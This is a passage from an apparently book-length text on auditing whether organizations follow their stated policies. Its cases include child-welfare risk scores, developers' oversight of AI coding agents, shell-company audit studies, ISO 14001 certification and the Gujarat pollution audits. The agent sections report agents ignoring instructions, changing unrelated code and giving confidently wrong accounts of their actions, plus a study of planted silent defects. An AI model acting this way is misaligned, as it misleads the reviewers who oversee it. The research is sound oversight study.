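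The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team planned to take no action on a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a report of sexual abuse, the team had decided against a new investigation because the child already had an open case. The score was 20, and a caseworker said they did not "feel comfortable" leaving it there. The team alerted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed combining the two reports.

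This can't be read as a rate of 2 in 207, because only some of the 207 referrals went to teams that could see a score. The count also leaves out any caseworker who silently reconsidered after seeing a score, because the transcripts record only what people said.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether referrals with higher scores were more likely to be investigated. They found no significant association. The estimated effect on the log-odds of investigation was −0.02 per point on the scale, with a standard error of 0.04. This result is less informative than the transcripts. The estimate is uncertain enough that a ten-point rise in the score could plausibly go with anything from a fall of about 60 per cent in the odds of investigation to a rise of about 80 per cent. Even a clear association would not have shown that the scores influenced anyone, since the caseworkers and the software both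 used the family's history with child welfare services.

The score had little influence, but the caseworkers do not seem to have consulted it just for show. They thought hardest about the scores that surprised them, and the researchers found no principled resistance to the software. We cannot judge from the transcripts whether the caseworkers were right to stick with their decisions. That would require finding out what later happened to the children, including those whose families the county did not investigate.

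### How developers say they oversee software agents

Much of the current interest in human oversight concerns AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little help. Programmers now use them to write and change software. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) held hour-long video interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, asking how they check what their agents do. The researchers did not watch anyone at work, so their findings are about what developers say they do.

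The developers described four kinds of oversight:

- They set limits before giving the agent a task, for instance by listing files that it must never delete.
- They worked out a plan with the agent and broke large tasks into small ones.
- They watched the agent while it worked and stepped in if necessary.
- They reviewed the result afterwards.

The developers rarely watched the agent at work, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. When they did look, they skimmed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers had already divided the work into small pieces that an agent could finish quickly. If so, a rule requiring people to monitor agents in real time would require something these developers rarely did, and a survey of real-time monitoring alone would miss the effort they put into planning.

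The developers talked about reviewing the agents' code more than any other form of oversight. This is hard because agents produce a lot of code, people are slower to read code they did not write, and an agent asked to fix one fault may change other things too. A thorough review means rereading everything after each correction, so the developers used shortcuts.

Some judged the work by reading the agent's short plan and assuming that the agent had followed it. Yet developers in the same study complained that agents ignore instructions and go off on tangents, and one said that an agent's explanation of its actions is wrong about 10 per cent of the time but always sounds confident.

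Many relied on tests, small programs that check whether the software behaves as expected. If the tests passed, they assumed the code was correct. Several pointed out that this works only as well as the tests do. One thought that people could stop reading the code altogether if they took full responsibility for making the tests match what the designers wanted. Human review would then move from the code to the tests, and an auditor would have to look for it there.

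Developers also skimmed lists of changes, summaries and the agent's stated reasons. One described checking that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". But this check compares the agent's work with its own account, and both could rest on the same misunderstanding of the task.

Developers tended to trust the agent when they knew little about a subject. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The developer had reviewed all the code but may not have known enough to recognize a mistake. Another ran the same request through two agents and felt more confident when their answers matched. Using two agents is better than using one, but both can make the same error.

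Standards also varied with the work. One developer, whose code formed part of a larger system, reported reading and approving every line. Others let their agents work freely on prototypes and demonstrations, where a mistake would do little harm. Company software typically records that a named person approved a change, but the entry would look the same whether that person read every line or only glanced at the test results. An auditor would have to watch some reviews, or at least ask, to find out which happened.

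In the 17 interviews, admissions of skimming are fairly believable, since developers have little reason to make themselves look careless to a researcher, but claims to have read every line deserve more caution. The researchers also recruited through their own contacts, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. They had hoped for a wider mix, but confidentiality agreements made people at other companies hesitant to take part. The five developers from other companies described similar experiences.

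The interview questions also shaped the answers. The interviewer asked what developers did before, during and after the agent's work, so the four kinds of oversight unsurprisingly fall into roughly those stages, and Dhanorkar and colleagues warn against treating the categories as exact. The developers were experienced, worked mainly for well-funded companies and gave their agents fairly small tasks. People who give agents tasks that take hours may have to monitor them differently. The findings describe the summer of 2025, and habits may have changed since.

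At first, one researcher saw the shortcuts as risky and the other saw them as a way of coping. After going back to the interviews, they settled on "imperfect-yet-necessary" and wrote in the published article that these are not lazy shortcuts. That is a reasonable description of the developers' motives, but interviews could not show how many faults got through, because developers do not know about the mistakes they missed.

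### What the observer may miss

An observer usually sees a few places for a limited time. The Douglas County transcripts come from one county soon after it introduced the software. Since then the county has updated the software, and the teams moved their meetings online during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study gives good evidence that caseworkers can consult a score and ignore it, and a believable explanation of why. It does not show how common this is in other counties, or whether it still happens in Douglas County.

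Practice can also catch up with policy after an observer's short visit, as it did in the organizations that Edelman studied. In *From Ritual to Reality*, Tilcsik (2010) traced how a gap between policy and practice opened and later closed in one post-Communist government agency. At first, staff who disliked a new formal policy kept working in their old ways despite it. But the agency also hired people to do the work that the policy required, and these people believed in it. As they gained influence, the agency began to follow the policy in practice. An observer who came only after that might not have suspected that there had ever been a gap.

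Organizations that let researchers in are probably more confident about what the researchers will find than those that refuse, which creates a bias that is difficult to measure. Douglas County was willing to film its own caseworkers, but a county with something to hide might have refused. An outside evaluator embedded in an AI company would also face bias, since the company could decide which meetings and systems the evaluator sees. Choosing shifts or meetings at random from a full list prevents managers from picking the best ones, but it doesn't correct for organizations that refuse to take part.

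People may also behave differently when they know someone is watching. In one Douglas County recording, a caseworker remarks that the research is "why they're watching us". Eiermann and colleagues thought self-censorship was unlikely, because caseworkers chatted freely about their personal interests and did not know what the researchers wanted to find out. The chatting is some reassurance, but caseworkers could chat freely on camera and still take more care over their cases. If the camera did make them more dutiful, they probably paid even less attention to the scores off camera.

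Observers can also misinterpret what they see. Suppose a team in Douglas County reads out a score of 9, says nothing about it and goes on to the next family. One observer might think the team was indifferent to the score, while another might think the team had already considered all the information it provided. The silence fits both interpretations, but an observer who expects the use of the score to be ceremonial will be tempted by the first. This is one reason to write down in advance what would count as a sign that the score influenced the team.

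### Letting others check the account

Readers cannot go back and watch the same meetings, so an ethnographer has to give them other ways to check the study. The most useful is a count that includes the total number of relevant cases. "Caseworkers often ignored the score" is too vague to test. Another researcher could test a statement like "In 31 of the 40 cases where the score contradicted the team, the team kept its decision and gave a reason" (the figures here are invented).

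It also helps to know who said what. Dhanorkar and colleagues label each quotation with the developer's number, so a reader can see whether one person supplied most of the evidence. In the Douglas County recordings, the researchers could tell speakers apart within a meeting by details such as their clothes, but could not track them between meetings. Two complaints about the software from different meetings may therefore come from two caseworkers or from the same one.

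Confidentiality often prevents researchers from sharing their raw material. The transcripts from Douglas County contain sensitive details about families, and Eiermann and colleagues are legally barred from sharing them and must destroy them when their agreement with the county ends. They have published their analysis code and a description of how they coded the discussions, so other researchers can judge whether the method was sensible but cannot check whether the transcripts support the conclusions. An auditor could arrange in advance for a second, independent person to read a random sample of the transcripts under the same confidentiality rules before they are destroyed.

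A good account also lets researchers predict what would happen in places the observer has never visited. If caseworkers ignore scores in the middle of the range, a county that started showing them only the extreme scores should see almost no change in its decisions. Another research team could test this without seeing the original transcripts.

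## What do test cases with known answers reveal?

An observer who watches a caseworker approve an application often cannot tell whether it deserved approval. The writer of a test case knows the right answer in advance, so an auditor only has to compare the caseworker's response with that answer.

Researchers use test cases in two designs. In an audit study, outsiders send an organization requests that look genuine but follow a script, or that are identical except for one detail. For example, an outsider could ask the benefits office which documents a claim requires. In a seeded test, the organization or its auditor places cases with known answers in a reviewer's normal workload and counts how many the reviewer gets right. The office's manager could do this by adding applications with wrong recommendations to the caseworkers' queue.

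### Asking for an untraceable company

A shell company does no real business but can own property and hold a bank account, so criminals use shell companies to hide money. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering, requires that every shell company be traceable to its real owner. Firms that form companies for customers therefore have to check who the customer is.

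In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report on a project that tested whether firms do this. In 2010 and 2011, researchers posed as 21 consultants from different countries who wanted to set up a company to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. They made 7,146 email approaches to almost 3,800 firms, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. They wrote again if a firm did not answer within about a week, and asked specifically about documents if its answer did not mention them.

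The researchers counted a reply as compliant if the firm demanded an authenticated copy of a photo identity document, partially compliant if an ordinary copy was enough, and non-compliant if the firm would form the company without any identification. They received 1,418 fully or partially compliant replies, 616 non-compliant replies and 747 refusals. The other 4,365 approaches got no answer.

The non-compliance rate depends heavily on the denominator. These percentages come from the researchers' counts, with the United States separated from the rest:

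| Non-compliant replies as a share of | United States | All other countries |
|---|---:|---:|
| All approaches | 9% | 8% |
| All replies | 42% | 16% |
| Replies from firms willing to form the company | 82% | 20% |

American firms left 78 per cent of approaches unanswered, probably because many serve only domestic customers. This is the only reason they look ordinary in the first row. The first row is still the right one for someone who wants an untraceable company, because it shows how many emails they would have to send. On average, that person would have to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens, but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A regulator who wants to know whether firms follow the rule when they accept a customer should look at the last row.

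Silence and refusals are hard to interpret. A firm may be too busy to answer, or it may have recognized a suspicious customer, as the rules intend. The researchers randomly varied how risky the customer appeared, which helped them tell these explanations apart. Firms refused high-risk and low-risk customers at similar rates, so most refusals were probably not a response to risk.

Some firms probably didn't reply because the request looked risky. *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015) found that firms answered less often when the email suggested a risk of corruption. Suggesting a link to terrorism reduced offers of anonymous companies, but it also reduced compliant replies. An auditor who counted only the anonymous offers would have mistaken the drop in offers for better compliance. Mentioning international law had no significant effect.

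Findley, Gullo and colleagues also compared firms' behaviour with a score for how strict each country's laws were on paper in 2010. The score was related to compliance but accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in it. The most important mismatch was in the United States, one of the largest suppliers of shell companies, where an auditor who read only the laws would have badly misjudged practice.

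In a second round in 2020 and 2021, non-compliant replies rose slightly, from about 9 to 10 per cent of approaches, although many countries had tightened their rules in the meantime. The researchers used a different pool of firms, so the rise is weak evidence that compliance declined. Several governments had also created public registers in which owners must declare themselves but need not prove who they are. The test gave credit only when firms demanded documents, so it could not detect any benefit from the registers.

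The emails also stopped before anyone bought a company. A firm that offers to skip the identity check might still ask for a passport when the customer pays. Good Authority's *For research we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, an account by one of the researchers, describes two completed purchases from 2012, when a journalist set up one company in Belize and another in Delaware. The Belize firm followed the identification rule, while the Delaware firm asked no questions. This fits the pattern in the emails, but two purchases cannot show how often a firm's first reply predicts what it does in the end. Completing a random sample of the purchases would give a better estimate.

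### Testing employers' diversity statements

An employer that says it values diversity hasn't promised anything that can be counted, but researchers can still test whether such employers treat applicants differently. In a résumé audit, researchers send employers applications that differ only in details such as a name associated with a racial group, and compare how often each version gets a callback.

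Kang and colleagues (2016) used this design in *Whitened résumés* to study résumé whitening, in which applicants hide or play down signs of their race. In a laboratory study, minority job seekers did relatively little whitening when they applied to an employer that presented itself as valuing diversity. The researchers then sent whitened and unwhitened résumés to real employers. Employers with diversity statements were no less likely than other employers to discriminate against the unwhitened résumés.

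Minority applicants may therefore be worse off if they believe the statement, because they reveal more about themselves to an employer that is just as likely to discriminate. The researchers could choose which résumés to send but not which employers published a statement. Employers that already had a problem with discrimination might have been more likely to publish one, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if an employer adopted or dropped its statement.

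A callback is only the first step towards a job. Equal callback rates would not rule out discrimination at the interview, and an employer might correct an early bias later. One pair of résumés is also weak evidence about an employer, because a recruiter may call one applicant and not the other for reasons unrelated to race. Researchers need many pairs to distinguish a pattern from chance.

### Placing known errors in a reviewer's work

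Airports use seeded cases to test baggage screeners. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, or displays an entirely fictional bag. The software records a hit if the screener reports the threat and a miss if the screener lets the bag through. After a hit, the screener sees a message saying that it was a test. Without such tests, an airport would have very little data on missed threats, because real bombs are rare and nobody may ever learn about a weapon that got through.

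The benefits office could do something similar. Experts would write fictional applications and attach wrong recommendations to some of them. The others should carry correct recommendations, because a caseworker who rejects every recommendation would catch all the errors. Caseworkers would receive these applications among their normal cases, and the office would intercept the decisions before it paid or refused anyone. Occasionally a software fault creates a similar test by accident.

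Suppose the caseworkers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, a catch rate of 60 per cent. Another 100 cases would probably give a slightly different result. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 50 to 70 per cent. If the caseworkers catch 70 of 100 the following year, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many seeded cases.

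A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If reviewers miss a fraction *p* of errors, the chance that they catch all of *n* seeded errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can look for the miss rate at which a perfect score would still occur 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If reviewers catch all of 100 seeded errors, their true miss rate could therefore still be as high as about 3 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, they would have to catch all of about 300 seeded errors.

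The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors got through. In one month, caseworkers in the benefits office corrected 18 of the software's wrong recommendations. If they catch 60 per cent of errors, the software made about 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30, and 12 reached applicants. The estimate would be 18 at a catch rate of 50 per cent and about 8 at 70 per cent. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to catch as the seeded ones. If the experts wrote easier cases, more real errors got through than estimated.

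### Silent defects in an AI agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an AI coding agent's work. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python programming tasks. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read, edit and test it, or ask the agent about it, before handing it over.

The code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which violated a requirement but still passed the check. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

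Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 per cent. Treating the 71 as independent gives an interval of about 28 to 51 per cent, but the uncertainty is larger because most participants contributed two results and the study used only six tasks. Participants fixed 8 per cent of the defects on one task and 75 per cent on another. A different choice of defects could have produced a much higher or lower average, so 39 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often human reviewers catch defects in general.

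The record of what participants did is more informative. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the automatic check, so an auditor who counted reviews would have reported an implementation rate of 92 per cent. But in 23 of those 65, the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code.

One task shows why this often failed. The agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the defect.

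In 35 cases participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they did not realize what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

Participants were also poor judges of whether they had succeeded. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more accurate. People who fixed one silent defect and missed the other usually said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. But people who gave higher ratings overall did not necessarily check more than those who gave lower ones, so an auditor could not use these ratings to compare reviewers.

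Computer logs gave some indication of whether participants had dealt with the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. When they dealt with the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Typing rate and cursor movement did not distinguish success from failure, so an auditor who treated constant activity as a sign of careful review could rank reviewers badly.

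Programming skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Expecting an error

Seeded cases can change the behaviour they are meant to measure, because reviewers who expect errors look harder for them. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. One participant, who had failed a task after expecting to pass all three, suspected that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully. Participants may also have improved through practice, and the experiment could not separate these explanations.

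The effect of a warning may fade quickly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. This finding is tentative because only six people supplied those 11 results and, overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure. If it holds up, the immediate feedback in tests such as threat image projection might make screeners more careful for a short while. That would help security, but a second test soon afterwards would overestimate how well they normally perform.

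The frequency of errors matters for the same reason. The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, far more often than many reviewers would expect in ordinary work. A caseworker who sees one wrong recommendation in 100 has much less reason to be suspicious. An auditor can plant fewer errors to keep the workload realistic, but will then need more time to collect enough of them for a precise estimate.

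Other features of the experiment could have made participants less careful than they would be at work. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and seemed to need less effort. The experiment also left out the preparation that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues, since participants received a fixed task and mainly had to find faults in the result. Their catch rate therefore covers only the last stage of oversight, when developers who plan well may have fewer defects left to find.

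Reviewers must also be unable to recognize the planted cases. If every fictional application in the benefits office has unusually tidy documents, caseworkers will soon learn to spot them. The auditor can test for this by asking experienced caseworkers to pick out the fictional applications from a mix of fictional and real ones. If they do no better than guessing, the cases are probably realistic enough. Errors taken from old applications are usually safer than invented ones, because the software has already made them at least once.

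### Deceiving the people under test

An audit study usually works only if the organization does not know about it. A firm that knew a researcher had written the email would ask for a passport, whatever it did for other customers. But the deception makes staff spend time on a customer who does not exist, in a study they have not agreed to join. Findley, Nielson and Sharman obtained clearance from a university ethics board before they posed as consultants to 1,264 firms for an earlier article on the shell-company tests, *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (2013).

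Ethics clearance does not make every test lawful. Asking a company-formation firm about its requirements is different from submitting a false claim for housing support, which could be fraud. An outside auditor would need permission from the benefits office or its regulator to submit such claims, and without it could ask only general questions about the rules.

Seeded tests need less deception because the organization has agreed to them. Managers can tell caseworkers that some applications are fictional without revealing which ones. This is fairer than secret testing, but it may make caseworkers more alert. If managers run the tests permanently, that extra care becomes part of normal practice, and the catch rate reflects how the office now works. If they stop after a month, the rate may overstate how well the office performs afterward.

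## Does a certificate show that the certified practice exists?

Customers, regulators and neighbours can rarely watch an organization from inside or test it with planted cases, so they often rely on a certificate from an outside auditor. ISO 14001, the environmental standard, is among the most widely used. More than 300,000 organizations held a certificate by 2014, according to *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017).

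An ISO 14001 certificate confirms that a facility has an environmental management system, which is a set of goals, procedures, training and checks for managing its environmental effects. It does not confirm that the facility pollutes less than other facilities or less than it did last year. Yin and Schmeidler (2008), in *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?*, stress that the standard governs process and sets no performance requirements. Facilities do not have to publish their emissions or do better than the law requires.

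### What a certification audit checks

*What Drives Substantive Versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001* (Iatridis and Kesidou, 2016) describes four steps that a company has to complete. The company first lists its effects on the environment and sets targets. It then trains staff and assigns duties to carry out the plan. Next, it measures its results against the targets. Finally, it corrects any departures from the standard, which auditors call non-conformities.

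Suppose a paint factory sets a target of cutting its solvent emissions by 5 per cent. The auditor checks that the factory has a target, has trained its staff, measures the emissions and acts on the results. If emissions fall by only 1 per cent, the factory can still meet the standard, because the standard does not say how far they must fall.

Boiral found in interviews at certified Canadian organizations that certification relies heavily on documents. The auditor returns about once a year, so a company can neglect the certified system for months and produce the evidence shortly before the visit. Iatridis and Kesidou treat this pattern as a sign of symbolic implementation.

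The auditor also has a reason to be lenient, because the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. A strict auditor may lose the customer to a more lenient one. Accountants who audit company finances and agencies that rate bonds often have the same conflict of interest.

### Certified facilities and working systems

King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, used data on 7,899 American factories from 1995 to 2001 to test whether certified factories were more likely to have a working environmental management system. Factories that generate enough toxic waste must report it to the US government each year, along with any changes they made to reduce it and where the ideas for those changes came from. The researchers counted a factory as having a working system if the ideas came from sources such as an internal pollution audit or a formal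 employee suggestion scheme.

Certified factories were more likely to have a working system by this measure, so a certificate was some evidence of one. The measure would miss a good system at a factory that made no changes. It also relies on factories' own reports, although they were reporting to a regulator and not trying to impress a certifier.

Many factories had working systems without a certificate. In the same data, 3,300 factories reported signs of such a system before 1995. The standard did not exist until 1996, so treating uncertified factories as having no system would have misclassified all of them.

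The number of certificates in a country is a poor guide to practice too. In Greece it rose from 455 in 2009 to 1,025 in 2013, during a severe economic crisis. Iatridis and Kesidou interviewed people at 45 certified Greek firms and found that some used the certificate symbolically, to keep up appearances at home, where outside pressure was weak. Others made substantive changes to their operations to save money or compete in foreign markets.

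### Good and bad implementation

If some certified facilities use their systems and others ignore them, an average for the whole group will conceal the difference. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, separated certified facilities by how well they had implemented the standard. Certified facilities as a group did not differ significantly from uncertified ones in environmental performance, and neither did low-quality implementers. High-quality implementers performed better than uncertified facilities.

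A customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell which certified facilities implemented the standard carefully. Those facilities performed better, but this does not establish that careful implementation was the cause. A facility with skilled managers and modern equipment may implement the standard well and also pollute less for other reasons.

Researchers comparing the quality of implementation often have to ask the facilities about it. Yin and Schmeidler surveyed all holders of American ISO 14001 certificates. Facilities that had built the standard into their daily operations were more likely to report that their environmental performance had improved, and more likely to credit the certificate for the improvement. The measures of implementation and success both came from this survey. A manager proud of the system may exaggerate both, which would produce a correlation even if the system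 did nothing.

*Does Symbolism Benefit Environmental and Business Performance* (Ferrón-Vílchez, 2016) used a more specific measure, the range of environmental impacts that a facility monitored. A question about monitoring is easier to answer accurately than one about commitment. Among 1,214 manufacturing facilities in seven countries, only certified facilities that monitored many impacts showed improvements in both environmental and business performance. The data still came from a survey, but a researcher could check the answers by asking for last month's readings from each instrument that the facility claimed to use.

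### Why studies of emissions disagree

Researchers disagree about whether certification reduces pollution. According to Yin and Schmeidler, Potoski and Prakash found in 2005 that certification improved facilities' environmental performance, while King and colleagues, among others, found that it added little.

These two conclusions differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Potoski and Prakash compared certified facilities with all others, including those that had no environmental management system. King and colleagues asked what certification added for a facility that already had a system. If having a system reduces pollution and the certificate adds nothing further, both findings could be right. The choice of comparison does not explain all of the disagreement, however, because Yin and Schmeidler found that studies making the same comparison also reached different conclusions.

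Selection could bias the results in either direction. King and colleagues compare a certificate to a college diploma, which can identify productive workers even if college taught them nothing, as long as productive people find it easier to graduate. Similarly, if cleaner factories can get certified more cheaply, certified factories will look cleaner even if certification changes nothing. But a dirty factory may seek a certificate because its neighbours are complaining. Certified factories could then look worse than others even while improving.

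To compare factories of different sizes and industries, King and colleagues predicted how much toxic waste each would generate:

ln(waste) = *a* + *b*₁ ln(employees) + *b*₂ [ln(employees)]² + *e*

Performance = −*e* ÷ σ

They weighted the waste by its toxicity and estimated the equation separately for each industry and year. The term *e* is the gap between actual and predicted waste, and σ puts the gap on a common scale. A factory that generates less waste than predicted gets a positive score.

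They then compared each factory's score with its own score in other years. This removes the effects of lasting differences between factories, such as a cleaner production process, but not the effects of changes that coincide with certification. A new manager might replace an old boiler and apply for a certificate in the same year, and the new boiler's effect on the score would look like the certificate's.

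The answer also depends on which outcome researchers measure. Boiral and colleagues reviewed 94 studies published between 1996 and 2015 and counted how many found an improvement.

| Outcome | Studies | Found an improvement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Energy and resource use | 13 | 12 |
| Waste | 19 | 16 |
| Air pollution | 16 | 10 |
| Environmental performance in general | 14 | 9 |
| Water contamination | 6 | 2 |

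A later study by Potoski and Prakash (2013) appears on both sides because it found a reduction in air pollution but no significant improvement in water pollution. Results for energy and materials may be better because saving them also saves money, but the review did not test this explanation.

The table does not show success rates for the standard, because it gives small and large studies the same weight and because a study that found no significant effect may have had too little data to detect one. More seriously, 81 per cent of the 94 studies measured environmental effects by people's perceptions, and only 14 per cent used emissions databases. In the studies that identified their respondents, these were usually environmental managers, who were often responsible for the system they were judging. Only 17 per cent of the studies addressed the risk that respondents would give flattering answers.

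The studies also came from an unrepresentative set of countries. China held about 35 per cent of the world's certificates but featured in only 11 per cent of the studies, and some of the Chinese research raised doubts about the professionalism of certifiers there. Overall, the literature gives reasonable grounds to think some facilities improve after certification, but it gives an outsider little help in identifying them.

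### Re-measuring what auditors reported in Gujarat

Most of these studies assumed that the auditors' work was reliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this directly in Gujarat, a heavily industrialized Indian state. The law required the audits, which were unrelated to ISO 14001, but there too the plants chose and paid their auditors. Because these auditors measured pollution, the researchers could measure it again and compare the results.

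Plants with a high potential to pollute had to be audited every year. Auditors visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollutants, and reported to the state regulator. The safeguards were strong on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for filing false reports.

Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, or roughly 480 dollars, for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. At the price plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

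The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants could no longer choose.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the average cost of doing the work.
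- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. The typical visit came 10 days after the auditor's. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

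Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. They had not told the auditors that this might happen.

The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the legal limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Auditors also reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, while the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. If plants had really been aiming to stay just within the law, the back-checks would have found a similar cluster there.

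Across all the pollutants, about 56 per cent of back-check readings were within the limit, but auditors reported about 85 per cent as within it. Even if auditors never wrongly reported a violation, only about 66 per cent of the readings they reported as compliant would have been so (56 ÷ 85). Assuming, without an audit, that every reading was compliant would have been right about 56 per cent of the time, so the audit report added fairly little information.

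Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, from 29 to roughly 5 in every 100 readings. By the same calculation, a reading reported as compliant now had about a 92 per cent chance of being compliant. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

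Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants in the new one, so the improvement does not seem to come from the new system attracting auditors who were already more honest. When the researchers compared results only within firms and subtracted the back-check readings, the estimate was in the same direction but less precise.

The plants could also have caused some of the gap between audits and back-checks. They knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, much as carmakers have made engines run cleaner during emissions tests. But plants under the new system also had advance notice, and arguably had more reason to prepare, so it is hard to explain the drop in false reports this way.

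### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was smaller and not statistically significant.

The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. An evaluation that measured only compliance would have missed most of the benefit.

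The size of the estimate also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

More accurate reports probably would not have had this effect if nobody had acted on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 per cent of the plants at least once. Voluntary certification seldom involves a threat like that, so better audits might make the information more accurate without changing what facilities do.

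The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus may have had an effect of its own. When it began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system and stayed about the same at plants under the old one. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomly assign the bonus. They argue that some of the changes would do little alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor might risk a back-check to keep a reputation for leniency.

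### Making a certificate better evidence

The Gujarat results suggest that a certificate is much better evidence of a practice when someone independent measures the practice again at a sample of sites. Even a small sample puts auditors at risk. If each report has a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, the probability that an auditor who invents *k* reports faces at least one is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, or 67 per cent for five invented reports and 89 per cent for ten. One mismatch proves little because pollution changes from day to day. It is better to judge auditors on their average error over many readings, which was the basis for the Gujarat bonus.

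A management system is harder to re-measure than emissions, but a second auditor could arrive unannounced at a random sample of certified factories, ask workers to demonstrate the procedures, and compare the findings with the first auditor's report. This would test whether the system existed, but emissions readings would still be needed to test whether it reduced pollution.

The same approach could work for a certificate confirming that caseworkers in the benefits office review every recommendation. A second auditor could draw a random sample of the cases the first auditor passed and ask the caseworkers what they found in each file.

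The second auditor must not depend on the organization or the first auditor for future work. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges were not allowed to audit the plants in the study, so they had no customers there to lose. The money for the central pool was raised for the experiment, so a permanent scheme would need another source, such as a fixed fee that every plant pays whatever the result.

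## Did signing a human rights treaty change what governments did?

Research on human rights treaties depends mostly on what monitors wrote at the time of the abuses. The researchers in Gujarat could check the auditors by measuring the pollution again, but nobody can now count the prisoners a government tortured in 1985. Researchers who interpret the monitors' reports differently have reached opposite conclusions about whether the treaties work.

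A government signs a treaty to state that it intends to join, and ratifies it to accept it as binding. Most studies look at ratification. The ratified treaty is the formal policy, and practice is how police, soldiers and prison guards treat people. By 2001, 124 countries had joined the United Nations Convention against Torture and 191 had joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child. A committee monitors each treaty but cannot enforce it.

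One of the first large statistical studies was Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002). It covered 166 countries and five areas of law, including torture and fair trials. Hathaway compared the records of countries that had ratified a treaty with those of countries that had not. For torture, she built a five-point scale from the US State Department's annual human rights reports. She did not find that treaties had improved practice, and countries that had ratified the torture convention tended to have worse records. Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, recalls that the findings dismayed many legal scholars.

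### Treaties and repression in 153 countries

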